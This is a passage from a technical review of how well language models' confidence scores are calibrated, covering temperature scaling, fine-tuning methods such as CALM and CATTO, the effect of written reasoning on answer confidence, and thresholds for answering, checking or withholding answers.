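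On MMLU, DACA lowered the ECE of the post-trained Gemma 3 12B from 23.68% to 8.60% without an answer key. Ordinary temperature scaling with an answer key lowered it to 9.75%. DACA probably did better because each of the 57 subjects had its own temperature, fitted on only a small set of questions.

The base model can come from a different family than the post-trained model. Gemma 3 12B's base version lowered GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2% to 7.0%, and Llama 3 8B, which was less well calibrated itself, lowered it from 21.2% to 8.0%. The method is therefore useful for commercial models that have no public base version, as long as the developer provides token probabilities.

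DACA only rescales the post-trained model's confidences with a temperature, so within a subject the model keeps all its answers and the order of its confidences hardly changes. A temperature can't change the order when questions have two options, but it sometimes can when they have four, because the rescaled top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. For example, one question might have probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 on two options, and another might have 0.85 on one option and 0.05 on each of the other three. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.60 and 0.58, so the order reverses.

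Using a different temperature for each subject adds some information. If the model is weak in law and strong in biology, a higher temperature for law will move its law answers down the overall confidence ranking. This helps identify difficult subjects, but it doesn't help identify the wrong answers within a subject.

Luo and colleagues also report that the answers above any given confidence threshold were more accurate after the repair. This isn't evidence of better ranking, because a stricter threshold on the original scores would have a similar effect. Flattening the probabilities lets fewer answers pass a threshold of 0.9, and those that still pass had the highest original scores.

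### Retraining for calibration

Xiao and colleagues instead fine-tuned four post-trained models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using cross-entropy on the right letter. The table shows ECE on new questions from the same three sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions the training did not include.

| Model | Original | Temperature | Fine-tuned | ARC: original | ARC: temperature | ARC: fine-tuned |
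|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning did better than a single temperature on familiar questions for every model. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning was clearly better for two models, while the temperature did as well or slightly better for the other two. Accuracy rose by one to four percentage points on the familiar questions, and the models favoured the responses people preferred about as often as before.

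In a second version, the models also learned to predict the text of the questions. Llama's accuracy on familiar questions rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, even with an added penalty for miscalibration. Training with only that penalty drove a model towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference with a theory of two regimes. They define a target model as the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. A model less accurate than the target is "calibratable", meaning that it can reach an ECE of zero without losing accuracy. A more accurate model is "non-calibratable" and must have some calibration error. If the target's accuracy is 60%, a model at 50% is calibratable and a model at 70% is not.

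The second regime follows from the definition, since a perfectly calibrated model with 70% accuracy would be the target. Such a model is easy to construct for the usual ECE by giving every top choice a confidence of 0.7, as in the constant forecast described earlier. The regimes may describe what fine-tuning tends to find, but they don't limit what is possible. The theory also doesn't cover discrimination.

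Later tests cast doubt on how reliably the fine-tuning works. Jin and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the original study, applied it to the same four models and measured an ECE of about 0.24 on each, even when the training and test questions came from the same sources. Their mix of questions and training settings differed somewhat from the original study's, but a robust method should not be so sensitive to those differences. Parikh and colleagues tested the version with the added penalty on Qwen 3 4B after DPO and found that it lowered ECE by only 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points.

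Jin and colleagues propose CALM, which combines two optimisation problems and is therefore a form of bilevel optimisation:

1. The lower level trains the model's weights to predict the answers in the training data.
2. The upper level adjusts a temperature and an offset for each token in the vocabulary, so that the model's predictions on other data become as spread out as possible.

The upper level needs no answer key and counteracts overconfidence. The lower level is meant to keep the model from spreading its probability evenly over everything. The table shows results on multiple-choice questions after training on Alpaca.

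| Model | Original ECE | Temperature | CALM | Original accuracy | Accuracy with CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

CALM lowered the ECE of all four models, but Mistral lost eight percentage points of accuracy, which would be a large loss for most users. Results for Llama and Mistral also varied noticeably between training runs. The upper level's objective always rewards more spread, even past the point where confidence matches accuracy. Jin and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the lowest ECE while keeping at least 80% of the original accuracy, so part of the calibration comes from using the correct answers to choose settings.

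When the test questions came from the same sources as the training questions, ordinary temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than CALM for all four models. It is probably the better choice for someone with a few hundred labelled questions similar to the ones the model will face. CALM is more promising for unfamiliar questions, including open-ended ones. When CALM was trained on one trivia set and tested on another, the models' average calibration error for meanings fell from 0.085 to 0.067.

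Both studies measured calibration and accuracy but not AUROC, so they can't show whether retraining made the models' confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones or only lowered it overall.

### Repairs that improve the ranking

*Know When You're Wrong* trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data, which covered all seven test tasks, and measured ECE and AUROC. Confidence was the probability of the chosen label for classification tasks, and the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer for trivia and mathematics. The table gives averages over the tasks.

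| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised training | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training improved the ranking as well as the calibration, so it did more than rescale the scores. The scores became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though the model did not answer more accurately. On trivia questions without supporting documents, AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908, while accuracy fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%.

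It is less clear that the base model had this information and supervised training restored it. The training data included the correct labels and verdicts on the model's own answers, so the model may have learned something new about when it tends to be wrong. The experiment did not include a base model for comparison or test tasks outside the training data.

For mathematics and trivia, the supervised examples were correct answers the model itself had written. Training on the original solutions in GSM8K reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions instead raised it to 94.6%.

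GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE compared with the starting model, and only DPO lowered AUROC, so the evidence that both methods degraded confidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The starting model had already been trained with GRPO, so the experiment could not show what reinforcement learning does to a well-calibrated model. It does show that more reinforcement learning on these tasks did little to improve how well confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones.

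CATTO adds a term to the DPO loss while preference training is still under way. For each token of the preferred response, the term is

z × (1 − c) + (1 − z) × c

where c is the model's confidence in its top token and z is an estimate of the probability that this token is right. Parikh and colleagues derive it from the average absolute difference between confidence and correctness, which can never be smaller than the ECE. They argue that lowering this upper limit should therefore improve calibration.

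The argument has a gap because absolute error is not a proper loss, so minimising it can push confidence towards certainty. With z = 0.6, the term equals 0.6 − 0.2c, which is lowest at c = 1, just as in the reward example. Moving from a confidence of 0.6 to 1 lowers the term from 0.48 to 0.40 but raises the ECE from 0 to 0.40. If CATTO improves calibration, the more likely cause is the matching term for rejected responses, which replaces z with 1 − z and so lowers the model's confidence in tokens it should not prefer.

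CATTO lowered ECE by 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points compared with DPO alone, with little change in accuracy. The models were still far from calibrated, with ECE between 15% and 26%.

In a separate test that bears on discrimination, Parikh and colleagues drew eight answers to each question and kept the one with the highest label confidence. On ANLI, this gave an accuracy of 68.5% for the DPO model and 81.5% for the CATTO model. Both models were right about 72% of the time when they gave a single answer by always choosing the most probable token. On CommonsenseQA, keeping the most confident answer gave 67.5% for DPO and 74.3% for CATTO, compared with about 73% for single answers.

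The DPO model's confidence was therefore a poor guide to which of its own answers to keep, and CATTO made it more useful. Parikh and colleagues had already chosen the best temperature for each method, so a better temperature is unlikely to explain the difference. But the result doesn't show whether a model's confidence is lower on the questions it gets wrong, so it can't replace an AUROC measured across questions. A model could choose well among answers to the same question and still be equally confident on easy and hard questions.

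## What written reasoning does to confidence in the final answer

When a model answers a multiple-choice question directly, the probability it assigns to the letter "B" is its confidence in option B. If it writes out its reasoning first, that probability also depends on what it has written. When the reasoning ends with "so option B is correct", the probability of "B" is close to 1, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

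A model that gives "B" a high probability after writing out reasoning that concludes B can still be well calibrated on the next token, because people who have just concluded that the answer is B nearly always write "B" next. But that probability indicates how well the answer follows from the reasoning, and the reasoning may be wrong.

For a question x, a reasoning text z and an answer y, the probabilities with and without the reasoning are related by

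p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where the sum covers every reasoning text the model could write. Suppose 60% of these texts lead to A and 40% to B, and each gives its own conclusion a final probability of 0.99. The model's overall probability for A is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. But a user who sees one solution finds a probability of 0.99 on its answer, even when that answer is B. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) treats p(y | x) as the confidence to aim for, and approximates it because nobody can sum over all possible reasoning texts.

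A single reasoning text can also contain evidence about whether its answer is right. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, therefore separate uncertainty about a question from uncertainty about an answer reached by a particular reasoning path. If a solution contains an arithmetic slip, confidence in its answer should fall even if the model usually solves the problem, but the final token gives little evidence of such slips.

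### The same questions with and without reasoning

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on MMLU with two prompts. One asked for the letter alone, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning first. With reasoning, the average probability of the chosen letter rose for all seven models, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. The table shows the ECE on all questions and on those where the model chose the same option with both prompts.

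| Model | All: direct | All: with reasoning | Same answer: direct | Same answer: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

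The last two columns are the clearest evidence. The answers are the same in both, so accuracy is too, and the rise in every model's ECE can only come from a change in confidence.

Two responses that Fu and colleagues selected show that a model's confidence can be only loosely related to its reasoning. One question asked which option is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model wrongly listed bradycardia (a slow heartbeat) as a symptom, then correctly chose it as the exception. Its confidence in that answer was about ten percentage points higher than without the reasoning, even though the reasoning contradicted the answer. In the other response, coherent but wrong reasoning led to a wrong letter with a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning. The final letter's probability may therefore still carry some information, but within a narrow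 range near 1.

### Answer tokens and whole solutions

Mathematics problems let researchers compare the probability a model gives its final answer with the probabilities it gives the working. Ma and colleagues tested five post-trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,319 school problems from GSM8K, 400 from GSMHard (similar problems with larger numbers) and 300 from SVAMP (also word problems).

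They computed four scores for each solution by taking the arithmetic or geometric mean of the token probabilities, over either the answer tokens alone or all the tokens. A single improbable token lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. For token probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30, the arithmetic mean is 0.82 and the geometric mean is 0.73.

The table gives the ECE of three of these scores next to the share of wrong answers. It leaves out the geometric mean of the answer tokens, whose ECE was always within 0.007 of the arithmetic mean's.

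| Model | Test | Share wrong | Answer tokens | All tokens, arithmetic | All tokens, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.117 |
| | GSMHard | 0.650 | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.320 |
| | SVAMP | 0.173 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.170 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 0.225 | 0.218 | 0.124 | 0.092 |
| | GSMHard | 0.742 | 0.725 | 0.636 | 0.597 |
| | SVAMP | 0.180 | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.035 |
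| DeepSeek-R1 8B | GSM8K | 0.350 | 0.304 | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| | GSMHard | 0.680 | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.556 |
| | SVAMP | 0.272 | 0.244 | 0.164 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3 8B (thinking) | GSM8K | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| | GSMHard | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 |
| | SVAMP | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| | GSMHard | 0.299 | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.256 |
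| | SVAMP | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0.025 |

These results reverse the usual ranking of tokens above sequences. The arithmetic mean over the whole solution had a lower ECE than the answer tokens in all 15 rows, and the geometric mean had a lower ECE in 13. The two exceptions were on SVAMP, where the geometric mean matched the answer tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and was slightly worse for Qwen3 8B. Ma and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that sequence scores did better for every model and test. Some of the other differences are also within the margin of error.

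The DeepSeek rows need extra caution because that model had learned to put its final answer in a box, while the test looked for a number after a "####" marker. Ma and colleagues think this mismatch is the main reason for the model's low accuracy. Every correct answer the test missed would also have made the model look more overconfident.

### When ECE only measures accuracy

In the table, the ECE of the answer tokens is almost the same as the share of wrong answers. This is what happens when confidence is stuck near 1. If every answer has a confidence of 1, all the answers fall into one bin, and

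ECE = |accuracy − 1| = 1 − accuracy

For the two Qwen models, the two columns agree to within 0.001. The largest gap in any bin is also almost equal to the average gap, which suggests nearly all the answers were in the top bin.

Qwen3 8B's ECE on GSM8K was only 0.042, comparable to the best results for base models on answer letters, because its confidence was about 1 and it got 95.8% of the problems right. On GSMHard its confidence was still about 1, but it got more answers wrong, and the ECE rose to 0.190.

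Müller and colleagues warn more generally that when a model's confidences fall within a narrow range, ECE depends mostly on how close that range is to the model's accuracy. The constant forecast of 0.7 described earlier is an extreme case. They therefore recommend looking at the distribution of confidences as well as the ECE.

The same effect can distort comparisons between prompts. Over all MMLU questions, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.13 to 0.11, although its confidence on unchanged answers became less accurate. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, leaving fewer wrong answers to be overconfident about. The Brier scores that Fu and colleagues report, which seem to add up the squared errors over all four options, also suggest that confidence collapsed toward 1. If every confidence were exactly 1, each wrong answer would add 2 to the total, and the Brier score would be twice the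 ECE. After reasoning, GPT-4o had a Brier score of 0.22 and an ECE of 0.11.

Müller and colleagues go further and argue that a collapsed model's scores no longer separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so rescaling cannot help. This is true if the scores are identical. But scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 look identical on a calibration chart and can still rank answers correctly. AUROC would detect this ranking, but Müller and colleagues only report AUROC and don't use it as a criterion.

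### Does the average follow difficulty?

A whole-solution average could have a low ECE for two reasons. The average might fall as problems get harder, or it might happen to be close to the model's accuracy on easy tests. Results from Llama 3.1 8B can help distinguish these explanations, because its accuracy was 0.824 on GSM8K and 0.350 on GSMHard.

The difference between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE, so with an ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K, average confidence there was between 0.77 and 0.88. On GSMHard the ECE was 0.457. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy of 0.350 plus 0.457, or about 0.81. Confidence was therefore around 0.8 on both tests while accuracy fell by 47 percentage points, so the low ECE on GSM8K looks mostly like a coincidence.

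For Llama 3.1 8B, the geometric mean had a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean on GSMHard and a higher one on the two easier tests. Ma and colleagues suggest that it does well on GSMHard because improbable steps are evidence of mistakes. That may be part of the reason, but the geometric mean is also never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and any lower score helps when a model is overconfident.

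Sampling settings may also affect average confidence. Llama 3.1 8B wrote its solutions at a temperature of 1, and the other four models used 0.6 or 0.7. A higher temperature makes a model choose improbable tokens more often, which lowers its average confidence for reasons unrelated to correctness. The other four models had average confidences of 0.89 to 0.97 on GSMHard, calculated the same way as before.

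The average token probability still contains some information about whether an individual answer is right. Ma and colleagues plotted its running value over Llama 3.1 8B's solutions to GSM8K. The curves for right and wrong solutions overlapped at first, since many solutions open with similar phrases, and then separated. The arithmetic mean had a Brier score of 0.131, slightly better than the 0.145 of a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy.

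On harder problems, confidence is also useful for ranking answers but poor as a numerical estimate. Li and colleagues tested eight post-trained models on MATH-500 and three sets of competition problems. Confidence averaged over the whole solution had a mean AUROC of about 0.73, but the mean ECE was 42.4% for the arithmetic mean and 39.3% for the geometric mean.

These ECEs are not comparable with the ones above. Qwen2.5 7B solved 76.1% of MATH-500, so overconfidence could produce an ECE of at most 23.9%, yet Li and colleagues report 45.3%. They computed ECE on repeated subsamples, and the figures are consistent with subsamples that had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In that case, the model's average confidence was about 0.95 on both MATH-500 and the AIME 2024 competition, although it solved only 12.6% of the AIME problems. That would be stronger evidence than the Llama comparison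 that average confidence doesn't follow difficulty.

Li and colleagues propose counting the tokens at which two models strongly disagree about what comes next. Confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 for each such token, to a minimum of 0.05. This score had a mean ECE of 13.0% on the same subsamples and an AUROC of 0.753. The idea came from a test of the *Attention Chain* method, which multiplies the probabilities of the reasoning tokens that the answer seems to depend on. Calibration generally improved when Li and colleagues replaced all these probabilities with one constant, because the method's benefit had come mainly from the number of tokens in the product.

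Solution length can also explain much of what a confidence score appears to detect. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) sampled 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. It tested the confidence score from DeepConf, a method for discarding bad solutions. The score is the lowest average token confidence over any window of 2,048 consecutive tokens. The table gives the score's AUROC for separating right from wrong solutions to the same problem.

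| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest solution first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest windowed confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, neither the score nor the plain average over the whole solution was better than chance. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, and a longer solution gives the windowed average more opportunities to reach a low point. The study covers one small model and measures confidence from the 20 most probable tokens at each step, so its findings may not apply to the averages that Ma and colleagues used. But they did not compare their averages with length, so length could account for some of the drift between right and wrong solutions.

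### Examining a finished solution again

Ma and colleagues also tried two scores that require extra computation. The first was P(True) for the finished solution. For the two Llama models, P(True) was much better calibrated than the answer tokens, with ECEs of 0.097 and 0.055 on GSM8K. For the DeepSeek and Qwen models, it made almost no difference. Appending the question about correctness to the existing solution, instead of starting a new prompt, cut token processing by 88% and gave an equal or lower ECE in 10 of the 15 cases.

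The second score used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Ma and colleagues kept the written solution fixed, ran the model over it several times with different parts switched off, and measured how much the probabilities of the answer tokens varied. On GSMHard, this score had the lowest ECE for each of the five models, including 0.152 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.028 for Qwen3 8B.

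That success depends on tuning the dropout rate, which Ma and colleagues chose for each model and test using 100 problems with known answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, changing the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 raised the ECE on those problems from 0.159 to 0.510. A higher rate generally lowers confidence, and four of the five models got a higher rate on GSMHard than on the easier tests. The labelled problems therefore provided rough information about how confident the model should be, which the untuned averages did not use.

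### Long answers to scientific questions

Müller and colleagues ran two experiments on a wider range of models and questions. The first measured the probabilities that up to 20 base, post-trained and reasoning models gave to answer letters on four multiple-choice tests, ranging from MMLU to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many post-trained models, with the exception of Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question.

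Among reasoning models, the letter probabilities collapsed onto one option in OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, as they did in ordinary post-trained models, but stayed spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, where calibration was about as good as in base models or better. Müller and colleagues observed that the written reasoning of gpt-oss and Magistral settled on an option early, while that of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options and included expressions of doubt. They suspect that differences in training are responsible, but the developers have not disclosed enough about their training to check.

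The developer can't be the whole explanation, since the answer tokens of Qwen3 8B were completely saturated on the mathematics problems above. The format may matter, because a written solution usually states its result just before the final answer, so the answer tokens only repeat a number. In the multiple-choice test, the letter came straight after the reasoning, which might have ended without settling on an answer. Magistral is also hard to compare with the others because its reasoning almost always ran past the 4,096-token limit, so the researchers cut it off and added a sentence announcing a single-letter answer.

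The second experiment tested confidence in long answers. Twelve post-trained and reasoning models wrote 685,000 responses to questions from eight sets (seven according to the abstract). Each set had 250 questions, and the models normally wrote ten responses to each prompt. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on SVAMP to 2,403 on GPQA. For multiple-choice questions, the model evaluated each option in a separate prompt. All four confidence methods scored the same responses, so differences between them can't be due to one method scoring easier answers.

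When Müller and colleagues asked models to state the probability that their answer was right, the models mostly gave the same few high values. In ordinary post-trained models, these values had no visible relation to accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially gpt-oss on difficult questions.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that reasoning models stated better calibrated confidences than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons, and that calibration improved as the reasoning went on. Because this result is relative, the confidences could still be far too high. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2's were far too high on competition problems, although its directly stated confidence ranked answers well, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.87. Asking for confidence also lowered average accuracy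 from 57.5% to between 44.9% and 51.5%, depending on the prompt.

Many models gave nearly all their answers a P(True) close to 1. P(True) is also the probability of an answer label, so the collapse seen in the first experiment affects it too.

Claim-conditioned probability scores each token by the share of probability on alternative tokens that would preserve the meaning, then multiplies these scores over the whole response. Over hundreds of tokens, the product was near zero whether the answer was right or wrong. Averaging token confidences gives values that are too high on long answers, so neither method gives a usable probability without further correction.

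Answer consistency, the share of the ten responses that reach the same answer, was the only method that worked well. Across models and question sets, accuracy rose with agreement, and Müller and colleagues judge the scores well calibrated. In the formula at the start of this section, each response samples a reasoning text z, so the share of responses that reach an answer y estimates p(y | x). Every other method in the experiment scores an answer from a single reasoning text.

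"Well calibrated" may be too strong, because the main comparison between methods uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. This measures whether accuracy rises steadily with confidence, not whether the two match. If accuracy rose in a straight line from 40% to 60% as confidence went from 0 to 100%, the correlation would be 1. The multiple-choice results also concern yes/no verdicts on single options, and "no" is correct for three out of four. Nakkiran and colleagues instead scored the most common final answer and found that step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident.

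Müller and colleagues name three situations where agreement can mislead. A question may be ambiguous and have several reasonable answers. The program or model that groups the answers may make mistakes, although three different judge models agreed on 97.7% of 10,000 responses. And a model may repeat the same error in most of its responses, as the commercial models evidently did on SimpleQA. More samples don't help in that case, because p(y | x) is itself close to 1 when nearly all the reasoning texts lead to the same wrong answer y.

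## Using model probabilities to accept, reject or check answers

A company that answers customers' questions with a language model can send each answer, withhold it or have an employee check it first. To automate that choice, it needs a confidence score for each answer and a rule for acting on the score. In 2023, Ren and colleagues had the model judge its written answers with a single letter, so that the score could use the probability of one token instead of the probability of the whole sequence.

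### Turning written answers into letters

In the basic method, Sample and Select, the model generates several candidate answers to a question. It then receives a second prompt that lists the candidates as options A, B, C and so on, and picks the best one. The probability of the chosen letter serves as the confidence in that answer.

The model may be biased toward certain letters or positions, as many of the models Zheng and colleagues tested were. Ren and colleagues checked for this in Google's PaLM-2 Large by averaging over every order of the candidates, which takes 24 runs for four candidates. Averaging raised accuracy by about half a percentage point and slightly lowered the AUROC, so they used a single order for the rest of the study.

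Questions with several right answers cause a bigger problem. Suppose a question asks for a prime number below 10 and the options are A) 2, B) 3, C) 5 and D) 7. The model may give each answer a probability near 1 when judging it alone, but the probabilities of the four letters must sum to 1, so each letter gets about 0.25. For the same reason, the least bad option can get 0.9 when all the options are wrong. Adding "none of the above" helps when every option is wrong, but not when several are right.

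Sample and Eval presents each candidate alone, so the candidates don't share probability. The model answers whether the candidate is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe" by choosing "A) Yes" or "B) No", and the probability of "Yes" is the score. This is P(True) with broader criteria for a good answer. All four primes can now score close to 1, but the model doesn't compare the candidates unless the prompt also lists the others.

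The hybrid method picks an answer by the model's letter choice and uses the probability of "Yes" as the confidence in that answer. In its fullest version, any probability the model puts on "none of the above" lowers that confidence.

Ren and colleagues tested the scores on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and on summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts. The table shows how often the answer with the best score was right and how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

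| Score | PaLM-2 accuracy | PaLM-2 AUROC | GPT-3 accuracy | GPT-3 AUROC | PaLM-2 AUROC, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 48.2% | 0.398 | 67.2% | 0.405 | 0.498 |
| Length-normalised | 52.8% | 0.501 | 67.2% | 0.421 | 0.532 |
| Sample and Select | 58.3% | 0.532 | 72.2% | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| Sample and Select, "none of the above" | 58.1% | 0.726 | – | – | 0.495 |
| Sample and Eval | 59.1% | 0.738 | 67.8% | 0.485 | 0.523 |
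| Sample and Eval, other candidates listed | 59.0% | 0.688 | 68.5% | 0.514 | 0.552 |
| Hybrid | 58.3% | 0.738 | 72.2% | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Hybrid, "none of the above" | 58.1% | 0.753 | – | – | 0.521 |

For PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.398, which means that wrong answers usually had a higher probability than right ones. Length normalisation brought the AUROC up to chance, so much of this reversal probably came from length. Self-evaluation gave an AUROC of about 0.75.

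The "none of the above" option made a big difference to Sample and Select, although Kadavath and colleagues had found that models choose it too rarely. The two results are compatible because the option's probability can be too low on every question and still be higher on those where every candidate is wrong. AUROC depends only on how the probabilities rank the questions.

The method helped much less with GPT-3, whose self-evaluation scores were all close to chance. GPT-3's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so Ren and colleagues could not test the versions with "none of the above". No score did well on summaries, and plain length normalisation beat the hybrid. The labels for the summaries came from a model that predicted human ratings with only 71% accuracy. Such errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5, so the scores may be somewhat better than they look. A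 different model labelled the TruthfulQA answers and agreed with people 90% to 95% of the time.

The advantage on PaLM-2 persisted when the model first criticised and revised its answers, with an AUROC of 0.727 for the fullest hybrid and 0.390 for the sequence probability. In the prompt's example, an answer that gives a date for Ronald Reagan's assassination is revised to say that he survived the shooting. Revision raised accuracy by six to eight percentage points. Self-evaluation adds one to two times the original running time.

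All these results concern ranking, which Ren and colleagues say they care about more than matching the true probabilities. Their study is evidence that a letter's probability can rank answers better than a sequence's probability, at least for one model and one set of questions, but not that the letter's probability is calibrated.

In newer tests, the advantage of P(True) seems to depend on the model and the task. Ma and colleagues compared it with the average token probability over the whole solution for five open models, and the average had the lower ECE in 12 of 15 cases. One exception was Llama 3.2 3B on the hard problems of GSMHard, where P(True) had an ECE of 0.251 and the average had 0.636. On database queries, Ramachandran and Sarawagi found that the product of token probabilities ranked answers nearly as well as a direct verdict.

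### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs four and no answer earns nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected value is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

This is positive when p is above 0.8, so the system should answer only above that threshold. In general, if the penalty for a wrong answer is c times the reward for a right one, the threshold is c / (c + 1).

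The rule works only if an answer with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being right. The table compares a calibrated model with an overconfident one. Both give the same answers to 1,600 questions, which are divided into four equal groups.

| Right answers in group | Calibrated score | Overconfident score | Points if answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.99 | +300 |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.97 | +100 |
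| 70% | 0.70 | 0.92 | −200 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.85 | −600 |

With calibrated scores, the system answers only the first two groups and earns 400 points, whereas with the overconfident scores it answers everything and loses 400. Both models have the same AUROC because they rank the groups in the same order.

Good ranking is enough for some purposes. If employees have time to check 400 answers, they can take the 400 with the lowest scores, which are the same for both models. A company with labelled examples could also find that the overconfident model needs a threshold of about 0.95 and earn the full 400 points. But it would have to search again whenever the point values changed, whereas with calibrated scores it can calculate the new threshold directly.

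Checking adds a second threshold. Suppose each check subtracts half a point from the company's score and always reveals whether the answer is right, and the company discards the wrong ones. Checking is then worth p − 0.5, which is better than sending the answer unchecked when p is below 0.875 and better than withholding it when p is above 0.5. The company should therefore check answers between these two thresholds, send those above and withhold those below.

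A threshold can also come from labelled data without any assumption that the score is a probability. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, do this in three steps:

1. The model answers n labelled questions, and each answer gets an uncertainty score, such as 1 divided by its length-normalised probability.
2. The user chooses the share of questions to answer, 1 − α, and sets the threshold so that this share of the labelled questions falls below it.
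3. The model answers a new question only if the uncertainty is at or below the threshold.

If the new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, the model will answer at least the chosen share of them and at most 1/(n + 1) more. Xu and colleagues also derive a lower bound on accuracy:

P(right, given that the model answers) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

Here c is the number of right answers among the n labelled ones, and 1 − β is roughly the share of those right answers that pass the threshold. Suppose the model gets 500 of 1,000 labelled questions right and the user wants it to answer 60% of questions. If 80% of the right answers pass, the bound is 0.8 / 0.601 × 0.5, or about 0.67. This is close to the share of passing answers that were right, which is 400 out of 600.

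The bound is less strict than it looks because the derivation treats the observed accuracy, c/n, as the model's true accuracy. With 50 labelled questions, c/n can easily be ten percentage points too high by chance.

The bound also applies to the average over all answers given, while the decision rule applies to each answer separately. In the example with four groups, answering the first three gives an average accuracy of 83%, which is above 80%, but earns only 200 points instead of 400.

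Across six question sets, the best version of Xu and colleagues' method, which also uses signals from inside the network, was right on an average of 75% of the questions it answered. This was the highest average of the methods they compared, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses four, it would still lose an average of a quarter of a point per answer.

### Recalibration with labelled answers

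A small set of labelled answers can be enough to correct scores that rank answers well but have the wrong values. Ma and colleagues tested two standard methods of doing this on their mathematics problems.

**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, a and b, in the formula

new confidence = σ(a × s + b)

where s is the log odds of the original score, ln(p / (1 − p)), and σ is the logistic function, which turns log odds back into a probability. The number a stretches or compresses the scores, and b moves them all up or down. For a yes/no score, a single temperature is the special case in which b is zero.

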